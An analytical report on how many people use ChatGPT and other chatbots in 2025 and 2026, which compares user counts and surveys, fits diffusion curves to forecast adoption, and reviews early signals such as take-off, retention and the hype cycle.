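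OpenAI counts people who log in to ChatGPT by their accounts, and those who don't by a cookie, a small file stored in the browser. Someone with two accounts can therefore count twice, as can someone who uses ChatGPT without logging in on both a phone and a laptop. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) takes this description from a footnote in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and universities, and adds that it is unclear when the company began including visitors without accounts in its public figures. Families that share an account lower the count, though probably by less than duplicates raise it. If the 1.2 billion users were all different people, they would make up about 15 percent of the world's population.

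### Rivals and paying subscribers

Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly active users in July 2026, according to PYMNTS. Monthly and weekly figures are not comparable, because someone who opens a chatbot once a month is counted in every monthly figure but in fewer than a quarter of weekly ones. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the ChatGPT app passed one billion monthly users in May, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time*. By monthly users, Gemini is close behind ChatGPT worldwide.

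The gap is much wider in the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 44 percent of adults used ChatGPT and about a quarter used Gemini. Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI came next, and about one in ten or fewer used Grok, Claude or Character.ai.

In the same survey, 49 percent of adults used any chatbot, so only about 5 percent used a rival without also using ChatGPT. The shares for ChatGPT and Gemini add up to almost 70 percent, which means at least a fifth of adults must have used both. Adding the companies' user counts together would therefore count many people twice, and a rival can grow without chatbots reaching anyone new.

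The number of people who pay for ChatGPT grew faster in 2026 than the number who use it. In February, OpenAI had more than 50 million individual subscribers and nine million paying business users, according to DoNews, or about 6.6 percent of weekly users. By December, individual and business subscribers together exceeded 100 million, according to 송 (2026), in *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용*, or about 8 percent of weekly users. The paying share had fallen between early 2024 and spring 2025. Paying is stronger evidence of value than signing up, but the total includes the cheap Go plan, so some of the increase may reflect a lower price.

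Advertising now covers part of the cost of free use. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's advertising business reached an annual rate of $1 billion in less than 200 days. The company is therefore less likely to save money by restricting the free version, a change that could have lowered the ceiling on adoption.

### Why the surveys differ

The longest regular series on Americans' use of generative AI comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, the online survey used for the comparison with the PC and the internet. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives quarterly adoption rates for adults aged 18 to 64.

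| Quarter | Use generative AI at work or elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 44.6% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 46.3% |
| First quarter 2025 | 48.0% |
| Second quarter 2025 | 51.9% |
| Third quarter 2025 | 54.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 55.9% |
| First quarter 2026 | 57.9% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 61.8% |

The economists originally published a figure of about 39 percent for August 2024. They later corrected it to the 44.6 percent in the table because their survey had first asked whether people had heard of generative AI. Comparing the original figure with the latest reading gives a rise of about 23 points instead of 17.

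Most of the gap between Pew's 49 percent and the 61.8 percent comes from age and timing. Pew included people aged 65 and over, only 23 percent of whom used chatbots. They make up roughly 23 percent of American adults, so the rate among younger adults must have been about 57 percent. The Real-Time Population Survey found 57.9 percent in the same quarter, and its figure rose four points by May. The match is partly luck, because the surveys measure different things. Someone who uses only an image generator counts as a user of generative AI but not of a chatbot.

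Pew also changed its question in 2026. It used to ask only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one, and now it asks everyone whether they ever use one. Dropping the filter probably raises the figure, as it did for the economists, while the new wording may lower it by excluding people who tried a chatbot once and stopped. The wording of the ChatGPT question changed similarly, so the rise in use from 34 percent in 2025 to 44 percent in 2026 is only approximate.

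The surveys disagree more about how often people use AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that nearly 90 percent of generative AI users use it every week but a quarter use it every day. In Pew's survey, about half of chatbot users, or about a quarter of all adults, used one daily. Question wording may explain the gap. A person who uses a chatbot every working day might describe that as "about once a day", but would not count as a daily user in a survey that asks about each day of the past week.

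Surveys differ on whether use at work is rising or falling. The Stanford lab reports that Gallup and the Real-Time Population Survey show use rising towards 50 percent, and that a survey by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues shows a decline.

### AI summaries in search results

Search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results. In Pew's survey, 60 percent of adults said they read these summaries, 30 percent said they did not, and 10 percent were not sure. More adults read the summaries than use chatbots, so at least 11 percent of adults read them without using a chatbot.

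Penetration depends heavily on whether the definition of an AI user includes those people. Respondents to the Real-Time Population Survey report whether they use generative AI, so each one decides whether reading a summary counts. When Pew asked more broadly about AI, nearly four in ten adults said they interacted with it at least several times a day, but only 16 percent used a chatbot that often.

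People who read AI summaries in search results also did not adopt anything in the sense used in diffusion research. The search company added the summaries, and people saw them while searching for something else, much as television buyers got 3D with a large screen. A company that counts these readers as users can report a huge increase in a single quarter without persuading anyone to try a new product. Chatbot use is therefore the better measure for a forecaster who wants to know how many people choose AI.

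### How much people use chatbots, and whether they stay

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50 percent more messages per day than when they joined and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The company sampled 0.1 percent of the accounts created between October 15, 2025 and May 1, 2026, followed them until the end of May, and compared each account's messages in the most recent 28 days with those in its first 28.

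The sample leaves out banned users, people under 18, and anyone who sent no messages in the 28 days after creating an account. The last group matters most because it includes everyone who signed up and never started. OpenAI also does not explain how it treated people who stopped later. If it dropped them from the average, the average could rise even if the remaining users' habits stayed the same.

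Suppose 100 people sign up. Fifty send one message a day and fifty send three, so the average is two. After six months, all the light users have quit and the heavy users still send three. The average among the remaining users is 50 percent higher, but total messages have fallen by a quarter. If OpenAI counted quitters as zero, the finding would be much stronger, since the remaining users would have had to send enough extra messages to replace those of everyone who left.

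The result also depends on about six and a half weeks of sign-ups, because only people who joined by the end of November 2025 had used ChatGPT for six months by the end of May 2026. Their sixth month fell in April or May, just after OpenAI released a new image tool that increased the use of pictures, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Data from a single group of sign-ups can't separate the effect of experience from the effect of a better product. The doubling in kinds of task is even weaker evidence, because the count includes every kind a person has ever tried and so cannot fall.

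ChatGPT's total number of users does not show how many people quit. It rose by 100 million between February and July 2026, which could mean that 100 million people joined and nobody left, or that 400 million joined and 300 million left.

Surveys of current use put a rough upper limit on how many people quit. In the Real-Time Population Survey, the share of adults using generative AI rose from 51.9 to 61.8 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. If 35 percent of users had quit in that year, about the rate for VR headsets, 18 percent of adults would have stopped. For use to rise as it did, 28 percent of adults would have had to start, or more than half of nonusers. Pew found that only 21 percent of people who did not use chatbots thought they were even somewhat likely to start within a year. Intentions are poor predictors, and some quitters come back, but the gap is wide enough to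 suggest that people give up generative AI much less often than they give up headsets. This comparison does not show how many people stay with a particular company's chatbot.

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses browsing data from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024, so it doesn't rely on people's answers about what they do online. It scores each household by how much of its browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, was on sites whose functions a chatbot could perform. Households with scores one standard deviation higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by December 2024. This supports the probit explanation of diffusion, in which people adopt a product once it is useful enough to them, but it does not rule out that people also copied each other.

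Blank and colleagues also found that households used ChatGPT mostly around productive tasks, such as education, job searches and research. After adopting it, they spent about as long on such tasks as before and far more time on leisure sites. The researchers infer that ChatGPT made the productive tasks faster. The increase in leisure browsing is more credible than its estimated size. The estimate implies that such browsing more than quadrupled, which is hard to believe for a typical household, and the data exclude phones.

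### Who joined later

Early users of new technologies tend to be young, well-off and male, and early chatbot users were too. Pew's February 2026 figures show which of these gaps remain.

| Group of American adults | Use chatbots |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 66% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 61% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 42% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% |
| Men | 50% |
| Women | 47% |
| Lower income | 41% |
| Middle income | 49% |
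| Upper income | 66% |

People in their thirties and forties have nearly caught up with the youngest adults. ChatGPT use rose over the past year in every age group except those under 30, whose use was already high. In 2024, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots. That gap has closed, but men are still more likely to use them every day (27 percent, compared with 20 percent of women).

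OpenAI's data show similar changes elsewhere. The share of messages from people over 35 rose in almost every country in the year to mid-2026, by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia. Users with typically feminine names now account for most use worldwide, although users with typically masculine names still dominate in countries such as Pakistan and Mali. OpenAI infers sex from first names and leaves out names it cannot classify. It knows ages only if users report them. The data also exclude company accounts, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), so they probably understate use at work.

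The income gap has lasted longer. Blank and colleagues found that richer and younger households adopted ChatGPT faster than others between 2022 and 2024, and that the gaps widened. Poorer households may still catch up, because when one group follows the same S-curve later than another, the two move apart before they converge. Suppose 20 percent of one group and 10 percent of another have adopted, and both follow logistic curves with the same speed and a ceiling of 100 percent. The second group will be at 31 percent when the first reaches 50, and at 80 percent when the first reaches 90, so the gap grows from 10 points to 19 and then shrinks back to 10. The gap would last if the second group had a lower ceiling, but early data cannot show whether it does.

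Among Americans who don't use chatbots, six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason, and fewer than a third said not knowing how to use them was. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

OpenAI reports that weekly users have grown fastest, relative to July 2023, in Africa, Asia and less developed countries. More than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English. Microsoft's figures show a widening gap between the Global North and South, which can happen even when use grows faster in poorer countries. If use rises from 1 to 5 percent in a poor country and from 10 to 30 percent in a rich one, it grows fivefold in the first and threefold in the second, but the gap widens from 9 to 25 percentage points. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed most in OpenAI's ranking of messages per person in the second quarter of 2026, but a rank does not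 show how far a country is behind the leaders.

### Agents for people who already have accounts

In autumn 2026, Meta and OpenAI began offering the public agents that can carry out tasks without waiting for a prompt. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots as direct competitors. Meta can promote Muse to people who already use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

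OpenAI first opened Dots to subscribers on its expensive Pro and Business Premium plans on September 29 (赛博禅心, 2026, *OpenAI年度发布会实录*). On December 2 it extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). A Dot can look for a better internet deal or request a refund when a recent purchase drops in price. It draws on the person's earlier ChatGPT conversations and can use more than 10,000 plugins, including Gmail and Instacart (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI розгортає агента Dots для ChatGPT Plus*).

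This installed base removes most of the delays that slowed earlier products, since a Plus subscriber needs no new device, account or payment. But Dots are available only on certain paid plans, which do not include Go, so fewer than 100 million people can use them, or at most about 8 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI also switches Dots on by default for companies on its Enterprise plan, so the number of people who have a Dot will be a poor measure of how many use one.

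Weekly use of OpenAI's existing agent products better indicates the starting point. ChatGPT Work, which completes longer tasks, and Codex, which writes software, together had more than 35 million weekly users in September, about 3 percent as many as ChatGPT, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). AI shopping has started more slowly. 송 reports that AI accounted for less than 1 percent of payments on Black Friday, a few days before Dots reached Plus subscribers.

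## Fitting a diffusion curve to chatbot use, and how past forecasts did

Generative AI use has now been surveyed often enough to fit a curve to the early years and extend it, as Frank Bass did with colour television. The most suitable series is the Real-Time Population Survey. In its first eight quarterly readings, Bick and colleagues found that the share of working-age adults using generative AI rose from 44.6 percent in August 2024 to 61.8 percent in May 2026.

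### Three curves through the same two readings

On a logistic curve, the ratio of current users to people still to come (the ceiling minus current users) grows by a constant percentage each year. If the ceiling for generative AI use is 80 percent of adults under 65, the ratio was 44.6/35.4, or 1.26, in August 2024 and 61.8/18.2, or 3.40, in May 2026. It grew 2.7-fold in 21 months, or 76 percent a year. At that rate, it would reach 7.9 in November 2027, when 71 percent of adults under 65 would be using generative AI.

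The table repeats the calculation for two other ceilings. All three curves pass exactly through the first and last readings.

| Ceiling | Yearly growth of the ratio | November 2027 | November 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 49% | 75% | 91% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% | 78% |
| 70% | 130% | 67% | 70% |

The forecasts are 8 points apart for November 2027 and 21 points apart for November 2030. Early data do not determine the ceiling here, just as they did not for television sets, and the choice of ceiling matters more the further ahead the forecast goes.

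The six readings in between test the ceiling only weakly. The curve with a ceiling of 100 percent misses them by 0.9 points on average, compared with 1.3 points for a ceiling of 80 and 2.1 for a ceiling of 70. That slightly favours the 100 percent ceiling, but each survey has about 5,000 respondents, so chance alone can move a reading by 1.4 points in either direction. All three curves lie on or above all six readings, which suggests that the May 2026 figure they all pass through was a little high.

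### The ninth reading

A newer figure supports that suspicion. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, the survey's public site, puts use at 60.8 percent in August 2026. The three curves had forecast 63.2 to 64.1 percent. The next table shows the forecasts from curves drawn through the August 2024 and August 2026 figures instead.

| Ceiling | November 2027 | November 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 86% |
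| 80% | 68% | 77% |
| 70% | 66% | 69% |

Adding one more reading lowers the highest forecast for 2027 by almost five points. It also reverses the test result, so the curve with a 70 percent ceiling now fits the readings in between best, with an average miss of 0.8 points, and the curve with a 100 percent ceiling fits them worst, at 1.3.

A curve drawn through two points is very sensitive to each of them, so a regression on all the readings is fairer. With eight readings, the regression had a typical error of 0.6 points for a ceiling of 100 percent and 1.0 for a ceiling of 70. With the ninth survey added, the error is 0.9 for both, so there is no longer evidence for the higher ceiling.

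Overall use fell by one point, which is within sampling error, but use at work fell much further. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that use at work rose from 40.7 percent of employed adults in November 2025 to 45.2 percent in May. By August, the tracker's figure was back down to 40.5 percent. The share of work hours spent using generative AI also fell, from 6.3 to 5.3 percent. Summer holidays might explain the drop, although overall use rose by 2.6 points between May and August 2025. Otherwise, either the survey reached a different mix of workers in one of the two quarters, or some people stopped using AI at work. The November survey should help show which explanation is right.

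### Why a logistic curve stands in for the Bass curve

The survey counts current users, so the version of the Bass equation with a quitting rate μ suits it better than the original. Leaving out p, whose effect is largest near launch, that version becomes

dF/dt = qF(1 − F) − μF = (q − μ) × F × (1 − F/K), where K = 1 − μ/q

This is a logistic curve with speed q − μ and ceiling K. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to current use therefore estimates the level at which joining and quitting balance, which can be well below the number of people who will ever try the product.

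The fit cannot separate the share of adults who will never use generative AI from the rate at which users quit. The curve with a ceiling of 80 percent has a speed of 0.57 a year. That could mean that a fifth of adults will never use generative AI and nobody who starts will stop. It could also mean that everybody is a potential user, q is 0.71, and users quit at a rate of 0.14 a year. Both readings give the same forecast, but the difference matters a lot to a company deciding whether to spend money on finding new users or on keeping the ones it has.

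The logistic curve also describes only the period it was fitted to. Extended back to November 2022, the three curves in the first table put use at between 20 and 29 percent of adults on the day ChatGPT launched, so actual growth must have been far quicker at the start and slower later. A curve without imitation starts from zero and slows down steadily, and it is even easier to fit. The first reading came 21 months after ChatGPT launched, and the eighth came 42 months after. Use rose by about 44.6 points in the first 21 months and by 17.2 in the next 21, or 0.386 times as much. If each later period of 21 months adds 0.386 times as much as the one before, use reaches 68 percent in November 2027 and levels off at 73 percent.

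That curve misses the six middle readings by 2.3 points on average, more than any of the logistic curves. This is probably because American use jumped while curious people tried a free product, then grew at a nearly steady rate of about 10 points a year, and neither equation describes both phases.

A forecaster who relied on earlier products would also have failed to predict the burst. The textbook values of p and q imply that 7 percent of eventual adopters have adopted after 21 months, but by that time almost 45 percent of working-age Americans were using generative AI.

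### Forecasts of American users

In August 2023, the research firm now called EMARKETER forecast that generative AI would have 77.8 million American users within two years of ChatGPT's release, more than twice the pace of smartphones or tablets. Lebow (2023), in *Generative AI adoption climbed faster than smartphones, tablets*, attributed this to people already owning the devices they needed.

The size of EMARKETER's error depends on which version of the Real-Time Population Survey we compare its forecast with. About 205 million Americans are aged 18 to 64. The survey's original estimate for late 2024, 39.6 percent, implies about 81 million users in that age group, which would make the forecast only 4 percent too low. The corrected figure for November 2024, 46.3 percent, implies 95 million, which would make it 18 percent too low. Including teenagers and people over 64 would raise both totals.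 EMARKETER may also have required more frequent use than the survey did, which would shrink the error. The forecast was good compared with those for headsets and mobile phones.

Lebow also expected growth to slow after an "unsustainably fast start", and in the United States it did. Growth averaged about 25 points a year up to August 2024 and about 10 from then until May 2026.

Other observers took the slowdown of 2023 for a decline. INFORMS's *Generative AI Adoption is Dwindling* described ChatGPT as almost a punchline in some circles and suggested that the first 100 million users had not stayed, at least for routine use. Many probably had left, as people who try a free website out of curiosity often do. But newcomers more than replaced them, and ChatGPT's weekly users doubled from 100 million in late 2023 to 200 million the following August. To predict from early users leaving that total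 use would fall, a forecaster would have needed to know how many people had not yet tried the product.

EMARKETER's more recent forecast is much more cautious. *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* projects that more than half of American internet users will use generative AI by 2027 and almost 60 percent by 2030. Adoption in the Real-Time Population Survey had already passed 60 percent in May 2026, but this does not refute the forecast, because the survey leaves out older people and EMARKETER counts internet users of all ages.

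According to Pew's figures, about 23 percent of American adults are 65 or over, and 23 percent of those used chatbots in February 2026. If use among younger adults levels off at 70 percent, the lowest of the three ceilings, and use among older adults never rises, roughly 59 percent of all adults would use chatbots. If use among older adults reached even 40 percent by 2030, the total would be about 63 percent. These estimates ignore children and the few adults who are offline, but they suggest that EMARKETER's forecast requires growth to stop almost completely, and soon. The forecast could still be right, because smart speaker ownership did stop growing that abruptly, but a forecaster who believes it should be able to explain why the remaining 40 percent won't use chatbots.

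### OpenAI's target of a billion users

OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to have one billion weekly active users by the end of 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had missed this goal and several monthly sales targets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The misses made some people in the company worry about whether it could afford its planned spending on data centres. OpenAI dismissed the report as "prime clickbait", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*.

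OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in early October 2025 and 900 million in late February 2026, so it probably ended 2025 with about 860 million, 14 percent short of the goal of 1 billion. From early October, reaching the goal would have required adding about 70 million users a month, faster than any pace the company had announced.

OpenAI passed a billion users at the end of July 2026, seven months late. CTV News reported that this figure covered all of the company's products, including Codex, though most of those users were on ChatGPT.

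Targets make poor forecasts because companies set them partly to motivate employees and reassure investors, so OpenAI's analysts may never have thought a billion was the most likely outcome. Outsiders should treat a target as closer to the top of the company's range than to the middle.

### The 200 million users that followed

Anyone fitting a curve to ChatGPT's user counts at the end of July 2026 would have seen percentage growth slowing. The last three milestones, 800 million, 900 million and one billion users, came about five months apart. With a ceiling of 1.8 billion, the ratio of users to remaining potential users at these milestones is 0.8, 1.0 and 1.25. The ratio grows by a quarter each time, so a logistic curve with that ceiling fits the three points perfectly. The curve gives 1.04 billion users at the end of September 2026 and does not reach 1.2 billion until about June 2027.

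Starting the series earlier makes the forecast lower still. A logistic curve through 500 million in March 2025, 800 million in October and one billion in July 2026 has a ceiling of about 1.04 billion. It forecasts 1.01 billion for the end of September, when growth would be almost over.

On September 29, OpenAI wrote of its "collective" 1.2 billion weekly users. That total was above one curve's ceiling and 160 million above the other's forecast, a gap equal to eight months of growth at the pace of early 2026. A simpler method, extending the fastest earlier pace on record of about 50 million users a month, would also have given too low a forecast, at 1.1 billion.

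Nobody outside OpenAI has established what caused the jump, but some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

Growth in the United States cannot account for the rise. Pew found that 56 percent of American adults, or about 150 million people, did not use ChatGPT in February. Even if all of them had joined, the total would have risen by less than 200 million. If the new users are in fact new people, most of them must live outside the United States. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, published in August, describes a narrowing gap in adoption between countries, which fits growth led by places where use had been low.

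The return to school probably contributed less to ChatGPT's growth than it seems to. ChatGPT gained about 50 million users a month between August and October 2025, no faster than in the preceding months.

GPT-6 Astra may have brought people back or drawn them from rivals, but growth slowed after the previous major release, GPT-5, in August 2025. Voice may have helped in countries where many people find typing difficult. According to IT之家, OpenAI's Adam Fry said in November that 250 million people a week spoke or dictated to ChatGPT, but without an earlier figure nobody can tell how many of them were new.

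OpenAI may have changed how it counts users. The word "collective" could mean that it added up the users of several products, although ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), other news reports and, later, Fry gave the number as ChatGPT's own. Adding products together would explain little, because the July total already included those products and the agent products had only 35 million weekly users in September, many of whom presumably also used ChatGPT.

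The jump also doesn't appear to come from counting visitors who do not log in. Radar Digital reports that a count including those visitors had passed 700 million at the end of July 2025, and OpenAI announced 700 million that August. OpenAI's public figure therefore almost certainly included them a year before the jump, so any change it made to its method in 2026 would have been a different one.

The new pace predicted growth no better than the old one had. Fry said ChatGPT was adding 100 million users every 30 days and that growth was speeding up. At that pace it would have had more than 1.4 billion users by early December, but DoNews was still reporting "over 1.2 billion". Rounding could hide a gain of at most 100 million.

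### Stating a range

A Bayesian version of the Bass model can express this uncertainty by giving each possible curve a weight and updating the weights as data arrive. A curve's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability of the new figure under that curve.

Suppose a forecaster using the American survey in May 2026 considers the three ceilings of 70, 80 and 100 percent. For each ceiling, growth might continue at the fitted speed or drop to half of it, because products sometimes stall. The forecaster has no reason to prefer any of the six combinations, so each gets a weight of about 17 percent. Survey errors and other noise have a standard deviation of two points, about twice what random sampling alone would produce in the difference between two surveys. In August the survey finds 60.8 percent.

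| Ceiling | Speed | Forecast for August 2026 | Weight after the August reading | Forecast for November 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | As fitted | 64.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 100% | Half | 63.0% | 19% | 80% |
| 80% | As fitted | 63.7% | 12% | 78% |
| 80% | Half | 62.8% | 21% | 74% |
| 70% | As fitted | 63.2% | 17% | 70% |
| 70% | Half | 62.5% | 23% | 69% |

Before the August reading, the forecaster would have put the chance that more than 75 percent of working-age adults will use generative AI in November 2030 at 50 percent. After it, the chance is about 40 percent. The full range is still 69 to 91 percent, because one survey cannot rule out any of the six curves. Together, the probability and the range describe what the forecaster knows more accurately than any one line in the table. All six curves start from the May reading and were too high in August, so a fuller version would also treat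 the true level in May as uncertain.

Maier and Scherer do the same with a continuous range of curves instead of six. They draw thousands of combinations of p, q, the ceiling and the amount of noise from the starting range. For each combination, they simulate a path in which sales wander randomly around the Bass curve, so the spread of paths reflects uncertainty about both which curve is right and how far sales will stray from it. When new sales figures arrive, they reweight the combinations and simulate again. They developed the method for insurers and applied it to electric cars in Germany.

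Their model assumes that random deviations are proportional to the number of people adopting at the time, so its forecasts are most certain when growth is slow. That is reasonable for cars, because a carmaker that sells few cars one month seldom sells a vast number the next, but it would cause trouble with a chatbot. Just before ChatGPT gained 200 million users, its growth was the slowest it had been in nearly two years. A free service can gain or lose users in a few weeks without building anything, so a forecaster should allow for sudden jumps at any stage of the curve.

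The starting range also has to include curves that look unlikely, because a curve given zero weight stays at zero regardless of new evidence. A forecaster who had ruled out ceilings above 1.1 billion users in July 2026 would still have ruled them out in October, whatever OpenAI announced. In the survey example, the lowest ceiling is 70 percent. If use stays near 61 percent for another year, the method will shift weight towards the slow curves, but it can't show that use has stopped growing, because none of the six curves levels off that low. Adding a ceiling of 62 percent with a small weight would allow for that possibility.

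For ChatGPT, past growth gives a better forecast range than a fitted curve. Averaged over longer periods, its weekly user count has grown by between about 10 million a month (late 2023 to August 2024) and about 42 million a month (the year to August 2025). If growth over the next year stays between those rates, ChatGPT will have between 1.3 and 1.7 billion weekly users in September 2027. Since the total jumped well beyond its earlier range in 2026, a forecaster should allow perhaps a one-in-five chance of an outcome outside these limits, including a fall.

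A range also needs a named measure and a plan in case that measure is no longer published. Radar Digital cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has told employees to prioritize a measure of expected future revenue, which makes active users less central. If OpenAI stops announcing weekly users, nobody will be able to check a forecast of them, but independent surveys such as Pew's and the Real-Time Population Survey do not depend on which metric the company chooses.

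## Which signals told lasting growth from hype

Smartphones and the internet each reached about nine in ten Americans, smart speakers levelled off at a little over a third, and VR headsets began dropping out of use faster than companies sold new ones. The outcome for chatbots is still unknown. Researchers have used much larger sets of products to test some of the early signals that might have helped a forecaster tell these products apart in their first three or four years.

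### Take-off

The marketing scholars Golder and Tellis published the first study of take-off, *Will It Ever Fly?*, in 1997. Many diffusion researchers had used sales data only from take-off onwards, leaving out the slow years before it. Golder and Tellis compared each year's percentage growth in sales with the level sales had grown from. A product with very low sales can double them without taking off, so their rule required faster growth when sales were low. It identified the right year for more than 90 percent of the household durables they studied.

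The 16 product categories introduced after the Second World War took off six years after launch on average. By then 1.7 percent of the market owned the product and its price had fallen to 63 percent of the launch price. Many products took off at prices near $1,000, $500 or $100. A model based mainly on price and penetration predicted the year of take-off with an average error of 1.9 years at launch and 1.2 years when take-off was a year away. The model does not show that price cuts cause take-off, since a company may cut its price because it expects sales to rise.

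In *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (2002), Agarwal and Bayus argue instead that early versions of a product are primitive, and that sales take off when new firms enter the market and quality improves, whether or not prices fall. ChatGPT fits neither account well, because it was free from the start and took off before most of its rivals existed.

All five products took off, but demand for headsets did not last, so take-off is not proof of lasting demand. If half of the headsets shipped in 2016 went to American homes, one per home, about 4 percent of American homes had one after a single year, more than twice the average penetration at take-off.

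### Retention and frequency of use

Use after purchase clearly separated headsets from smart speakers. More than half of Meta's Quest headsets were idle six months after purchase, while 69 percent of speaker owners used theirs every day. But Meta had the headset figure before any outside forecaster did, and it became public only in 2022, six years after the first expensive headsets went on sale.

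Good retention also did not mean that a product would reach most people, as smart speakers show. Retention rates can't be calculated from the smartphone and internet surveys, because they counted users at each date without following the same people. Chatbot users seem to quit much less often than headset owners did.

### Growth without subsidies

Whether users eventually cover a product's cost is a more useful signal than whether the product is subsidized. Carriers recovered the cost of cheap smartphones through monthly contracts, whereas Amazon and Meta did not recover their losses on speakers and headsets. The size of those losses became public too late to help an early forecaster. ChatGPT's position is mixed, because about 8 percent of its weekly users pay and advertising has only begun to cover the cost of the rest.

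### Spread beyond the first enthusiasts

In 1991 the consultant Geoffrey Moore argued that a "chasm" separates a technology's early adopters from the early majority. The two groups want different things, so praise from enthusiasts does little to persuade ordinary buyers. If the enthusiasts have all bought before ordinary buyers start, sales dip and then recover, a pattern marketing scholars call a saddle.

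In *Getting a Grip on the Saddle*, Chandrasekaran and Tellis looked for saddles in the sales of ten products in 19 countries, mostly between 1950 and 2008. By their definition, a saddle started when sales fell for at least two years in a row, to at least 10 percent below the earlier peak. They found such a fall in 148 of 156 national sales histories. At the lowest point of the average saddle, sales were 29 percent below the peak.

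| | PCs, VCRs, DVD players and video cameras | Kitchen and laundry appliances |
|---|---|---|
| Histories with a fall in sales | 52 of 59 | 96 of 97 |
| Average time from take-off to the fall | 6.7 years | 10.3 years |
| Average penetration when the fall began | 26% | 33% |
| Histories that regained the old peak | 36 | 84 |
| Average time to regain it | 6.6 years | 8.5 years |

Some sales that had not recovered may have done so after the data ended. By then, DVD player sales had regained their peak in only one of the ten countries where they had fallen.

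Golder and Tellis (2004), in *Growing, Growing, Gone*, found a similar pattern across 30 product categories. Sales grew 45 percent a year for eight years, about twentyfold in total, then fell 15 percent and stayed below the peak for five years. The slowdown came when 34 percent of the population owned the product, about half the share that eventually did. Products whose sales jumped most at take-off also tended to have the largest declines later.

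The causes of saddles are less certain. Chandrasekaran and Tellis found evidence for technological change, which can lead buyers to wait for a better version, in both electronics and appliances. They also found evidence for chasms in electronics and for recessions in appliances. They could not observe chasms directly, so they tested whether a country's sales fell near the penetration at which the same product had faltered elsewhere. Anything else that makes a product stall at a similar level everywhere would give the same result. They measured technological change by counting patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. For electronics, a high count went with both the start of a saddle and the recovery, so a manager can't use it to predict which is coming.

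Penetration alone cannot show that a product has moved beyond its enthusiasts. Chandrasekaran and Tellis cite an estimate by Muller and Yogev that ordinary buyers start to outnumber early ones between 3 and 33 percent penetration, depending on the product. The timing of a fall in sales is more informative. Headset shipments fell in the year after the first big launches, whereas saddles in electronics began nearly seven years after take-off on average. Headset shipments passed their 2016 peak in 2021, completing a saddle under the two-year rule, but they promptly fell again, so the recovery was as poor a guide to lasting growth as the original launch.

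### Infrastructure already in place

Existing infrastructure helps predict how quickly a product can start spreading, as it did in the comparison of countries, but not how far it will spread. The internet reached nearly everyone even though many homes had no computer in 1995. Smart speakers needed little more than a home internet connection, but their adoption levelled off.

### Press attention and the hype cycle

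Gartner's hype cycle is the best-known attempt to use press attention and expectations as a signal. Its curve has five stages: a technology trigger, a peak of inflated expectations, a trough of disillusionment, a slope of enlightenment and a plateau of productivity. According to Gartner, a technology often takes three to five years to pass through the cycle, and some drop out.

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 technologies through Gartner's energy and utility reports from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and electricity generation from gasified coal), they compared Gartner's placements with counts of news articles and search requests. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and proposed basing it on a mathematical model, since the hype cycle curve has no equation for calculating a technology's position. Dedehayir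 and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own data and found inconsistencies. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014), which tries to give the curve a theoretical basis, acknowledges that researchers had had little success in verifying it.

The investor Michael Mullany reviewed 20 years of Gartner's hype cycle charts, and his firm, Icon Ventures, said the predictions had held up "not that well". The review found that many technologies died and that others progressed with little attention, according to a summary in *Worth Reading* (2020). Smartphones are an example of the second kind. The blogger David Gerard points out that they appeared on the charts' "slope of enlightenment" in 2006 without ever having been at the peak.

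Some evidence does support the hype cycle. Truong (2025), in *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, cites a study of 151 technologies in which most went through all five stages. Truong also analysed the sentiment of tweets about generative AI over time and concluded that the cycle applies to it. Researchers may disagree because two analysts can read the same news coverage differently and so place a technology at different points on the curve. Social media sentiment also measures what people think of a product, which can fall while use rises.

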